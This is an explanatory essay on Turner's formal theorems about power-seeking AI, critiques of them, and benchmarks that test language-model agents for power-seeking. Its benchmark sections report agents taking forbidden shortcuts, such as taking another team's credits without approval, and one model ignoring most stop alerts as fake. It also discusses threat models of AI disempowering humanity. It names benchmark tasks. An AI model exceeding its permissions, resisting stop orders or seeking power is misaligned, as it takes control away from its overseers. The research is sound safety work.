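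One attempt chooses a single reward function uniformly and gives it all the weight. This isn't quite equivalent to using one uniform goal distribution, though the author considers it so. For the robot that can switch off or go on to one of three rooms, the prior gives a probability of 3/4 that the hall has more POWER than the off state, whereas under a single uniform goal distribution the hall simply has more. Counting orderings already gave us the 3/4 figure, so the prior adds nothing new. The other attempt uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way of generating random distributions. The process must be centred on some distribution, and the author chose the uniform one, so the result again depends mostly on that choice. The process also produces only distributions concentrated on separate points, which leaves out every continuous one.

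Two failed attempts in a short post don't show that a good prior is impossible, and the author is still optimistic that the structure of reward functions will suggest one. But the failures help explain why Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements. Orbits are finite, so one can prove theorems by pairing their members, even though few people would have chosen orbits as the natural meaning of "most".

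## What researchers wanted the measures for

Small environments are easier to handle mathematically, and they also suit researchers who want to show that something can happen. That takes only one example, and a small example is easier to check.

When Turner wrote the 2019 paper on attainable utility preservation, he couldn't formally explain why the method worked with random auxiliary goals. He told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* partly to find out. He worked through small MDPs, asking what the method would do in each, and realised that the answer would also help explain instrumental convergence.

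Turner also wanted to explain why a wrong goal might be disastrous rather than just disappointing. Under Goodhart's law, optimising a stand-in for what you want tends to get you less of what you want. A school that cares only about test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, but the result isn't usually catastrophic. Turner thought power-seeking was a large part of the explanation. In an early talk, published under his username TurnTrout, he called this the catastrophic convergence conjecture: if an AI system with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, it does so because it seeks power.

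A toy environment is enough to answer the critics who thought that only human-like motives could make a machine avoid shutdown. The robot that chooses between an off state and three rooms has no instincts, yet most ways of ranking those four states favour staying on. A theorem about every computable environment wouldn't make this answer stronger.

In the AXRP interview, Turner said that the paper by itself shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of real-world risk, because it covers only optimal policies and agents that see everything. He mainly wanted to know exactly what the argument depends on, so that designers could find the best place to break it. Persuading other researchers in the field mattered less, since they broadly agreed with him already. He thought perhaps a handful had shifted their views significantly. A few grew suspicious of his model because it implied that agents sometimes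 don't tend to seek power.

Finite environments also made it easier for Turner to choose how to weight goals. After his talk, an audience member objected that averaging over goals requires a weighting, and that power seems to appear only under particular weightings. Turner answered that with finitely many states, one can use the distribution that assumes the least about rewards. He didn't know what the equivalent would be for an infinite space of utility functions, but said he didn't have to worry about the problems of a universal prior as long as the theorems covered only finite MDPs.

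He also wanted results that applied beyond small environments. He told AXRP that he tried to generalise his results every three months or so for about a year, and made no progress until he found the right way to state them. He looked for the smallest example that still confused him as a way of reaching general results.

### What Turner announced and what followed

In the same AXRP interview, Turner listed extensions he hoped for or was already working on. The table compares them with the later work.

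| Extension | What followed |
|---|---|
| Agents that don't optimise perfectly | Turner and Tadepalli's theorem of 2022 |
| Agents that see only part of the world | The theorem about lotteries covers them, if the probabilities match exactly |
| Goals defined by a few features of the world | One worked case, the reward for four items in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Environments that are only almost symmetric | No general theorem; Tarsney's proof suggests that one would need further assumptions about goals |
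| Several agents with partly shared interests | Harris's gridworld experiments, but no general theorem |
| Agents unsure about their world or their goal | Apparently no theorem from Turner |
| Attainable utility preservation in a simulated 3D world | Apparently no published test |

The last two entries are weaker than the others because a result may exist in a thesis chapter or blog post that few people cite.

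The counting theorems may fail for goals defined by features, including goals that people could plausibly write down, and bigger environments don't fix this. The theorems rely on swapping the values that a goal gives to different states, but the swapped goal can be impossible to express with the same features. Suppose a robot's goal is a weighted sum of a clean kitchen and a charged battery. It gives 3 points to "clean and charged", 2 to "clean and flat", 1 to "dirty and charged" and 0 to "dirty and flat". If we swap the first two values, the robot prefers a flat battery when the kitchen is clean and a charged one when it is dirty. No fixed pair of weights can express that, so the problem can arise even in a world with four states.

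Turner was optimistic about environments that are almost symmetric. He said on the AXRP podcast that changing one transition probability by 0.0001 shouldn't invalidate the theorems. He is surely right for a single smooth goal distribution, because the chance that an action is optimal then changes only slightly. But the theorems compare distributions across whole orbits, including ones concentrated on goals for which the tiny difference determines which action is optimal.

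### Being well placed is not taking over

Thorstad argues that even if someone proved all of these extensions, the practical question would still be open, because the theorems establish a different premise from the one the argument for catastrophe depends on. He calls this "premise shifting".

In Turner's theorems, an agent has more power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. To conclude that the agent would permanently disempower humanity, we need to know something about what it wants and what it would count as success.

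He makes a similar complaint about shutdown. If an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity, a theorem about avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't switch it off, but not why it was trying to disempower them.

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers how their theorems might support this conjecture. An agent that wants to keep its options open might take resources to widen its choices and to stop people from using those resources to restrict it. But he cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could also close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

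The best reply to this objection comes from remarks Turner made to AXRP some years earlier. Power helps with almost everything, so people already compete for it and have probably used up most of the easy ways to gain it. Turner would be surprised to find a trick that made him president within a week, but a trick that improved his research output seemed far more plausible to him because few people are looking for one. He therefore expected that most straightforward ways for an AI system to gain power would involve taking it from people. The agent could do this without wanting to disempower anyone. For example, an agent that wanted to save the whales would be better placed to do so if it controlled the world's fishing fleets, but their present owners would lose that control.

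This reply is plausible, but its main premise comes from observing human societies, not from the theorems. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that someone who invents the computer and sells it to others gives everybody more power. He suggested that agents might all gain at first, then fight over the division once nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Turner said he had no formal results on this but would like to see some.

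He did have a preliminary result with Jacob Stavrianos for games in which the players' scores always add up to the same total. They measured a player's power by the best score that player could get against the others' actual play. Take two beginners at chess, with 1 point for a win and half a point each for a draw. Either could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so each has a power of 1, and the sum is 2. If both play so well that neither could improve by changing strategy, they are in equilibrium and the sum falls to 1. In all such games, the sum is never below the fixed total, and equals it only in equilibrium. So competent opponents leave each other less power, but the result covers only games of pure conflict, and people and AI systems would have some interests in common.

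Extending the single-agent theorems to AIXI's class of environments wouldn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the result would still describe one agent's position. A theorem about two agents with partly shared interests would bear on the objection more directly, even if it covered only small, fully observed worlds.

Assuming perfect optimality can also hide the behaviour people worry about. On AXRP, Filan raised with Turner the old example of an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. Such an agent seems to need an enormous number of computers, but the optimal policy just writes down the correct digits, so extra computers needn't help it in the formal model. Turner attributed this partly to formalisms that can't represent an agent thinking about its own thinking. The problem would remain in a richer environment if the definition still gave the agent perfect answers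 without any computation.

### Testing the systems themselves

Anyone who mainly wants to know whether a particular AI system seeks power can put it in a situation where it has an opportunity and a reason to do so, then watch what it does. This test doesn't require a goal distribution or an optimal policy, and it became much easier to run once language models could use computers.

An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) takes its definition of power-seeking from Pan and colleagues. By this definition, an AI system seeks power if it tries to gain resources, escape supervision or avoid shutdown more than its tasks require.

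Azarm and her co-authors had seven language models administer an isolated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, such as setting up a login service or creating an account that could only read certain files. It did this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. Some conditions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests, some included a notice that people would review its approach, and one included both.

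A language model then judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and widen its role, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can at least detect blatant cases. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had marked harmless and assumed the rest were harmless.

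This definition depends mostly on the word "necessary", which requires interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and started on the next one in the queue before receiving its instructions. The judge flagged some of this as power-seeking, but Azarm and colleagues attributed some of the flagged behaviour to hallucination or lack of ability. They had also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice.

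The researchers scored refusals to abandon a task separately from power-seeking, even though the definition of power-seeking mentions resisting termination. Claude Opus 4.6 has a power-seeking rate of about 1%, but it refused to obey 60 to 70% of the alerts that told it to stop work, on the grounds that they looked fake. Counting those refusals as power-seeking would have made its rate much higher.

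*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) relies less on judgement. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, and a program checks the computer's final state to determine whether the agent took the shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of credits. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

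Researchers ran ten models through eight versions of every task, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), including two cases added by hand. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

Comparing the versions is more informative than the average. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut and left the official procedure open, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 of 210. Describing success as critical made no difference. In two other versions, where the rules allowed the shortcut, the reported differences imply that models took it about 17 times when it helped with the task and about once when it didn't.

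The models responded to how useful the shortcut was, much as theories of instrumental goals would predict. But about 18 of the 86 cases come from the two versions that allowed the shortcut, so the overall rate doesn't measure only disobedience. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Each task has its own objective, and a shortcut that helps with one may be useless for others. Testing convergence would require keeping the options fixed and varying the goal, as the theorems do.

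In a follow-up on three tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. Either an approved way to report the obstacle or a reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18. The reminder didn't change the agent's available actions, so a measure based only on those actions would miss its effect.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 benchmark better known as InstrumentalEval, covers a wider range of behaviour. A language model grades responses against written criteria for self-preservation, acquiring resources, strategic deception and similar behaviour, according to UK AISI's *InstrumentalEval* page, which describes a version of the benchmark for general use. The criteria define what is being measured, so different criteria could give a different score.

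There is little reason to expect these scores to carry over to other environments. Three of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* produced 73 of the 86 cases, so a different selection of tasks would have given a different average. Azarm and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond Linux administration, and that 25 turns per task may be too few for instrumental behaviour to emerge. Later models may also behave differently from those the two groups tested.

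Both tests included Claude Opus 4.6. One estimated a rate of 1.03%, and the other found no cases in 168 attempts. If both tests measured the same thing and the attempts were independent, a model with a true rate of 1.03% would still produce no cases in 168 attempts about 18% of the time. The samples are too small to show whether the scores agree.

The tests have mostly replaced the formal measures without using them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite the theorems as a reason to think the question about AI systems is well defined, but they score actions by the rules of each task. Neither they nor Azarm and her co-authors calculate POWER or empowerment, although Song and colleagues have estimated empowerment from transcripts of language-model agents.

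### Who works on this, and who stopped

Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on these measures, and there is very little other evidence of how many there are. Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that AI alignment had a lot of smart people but not a lot of people. He meant the whole field, which has changed since then.

Thorstad refers to several follow-up theorems and names three papers, but only two of the three are relevant, one by Turner and Tadepalli and one by Krakovna and Kramar. The other reference is to a chapter by a different Turner about brain enhancement and merging with AI.

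Harris released POWERplay, open-source tools for experiments on power-seeking, in October 2022. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page lists the announcement with no comments, and a post from the same month about single-agent experiments with four. This suggests limited discussion on that forum, but people can use software without commenting on it.

There is better evidence about why Turner's interests changed. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had lost much of his hope that attainable utility preservation could restrain very capable systems. He expected competing firms to keep relaxing the limit on how much impact their systems could have. The method also doesn't help if training produces a system with a different goal from the one its designers specified. He had also come to doubt that maximising any objective was the right way to think about a safe system. In 2023 he also warned against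 treating reward functions as agents' goals.

These are one researcher's reasons, but they matter more than usual because he developed so much of the theory. Other researchers remained interested. Gallow and Tarsney took up the question in philosophy after 2023, and much of the work on empowerment in language-model agents and on preserving people's power dates from 2025 and 2026.
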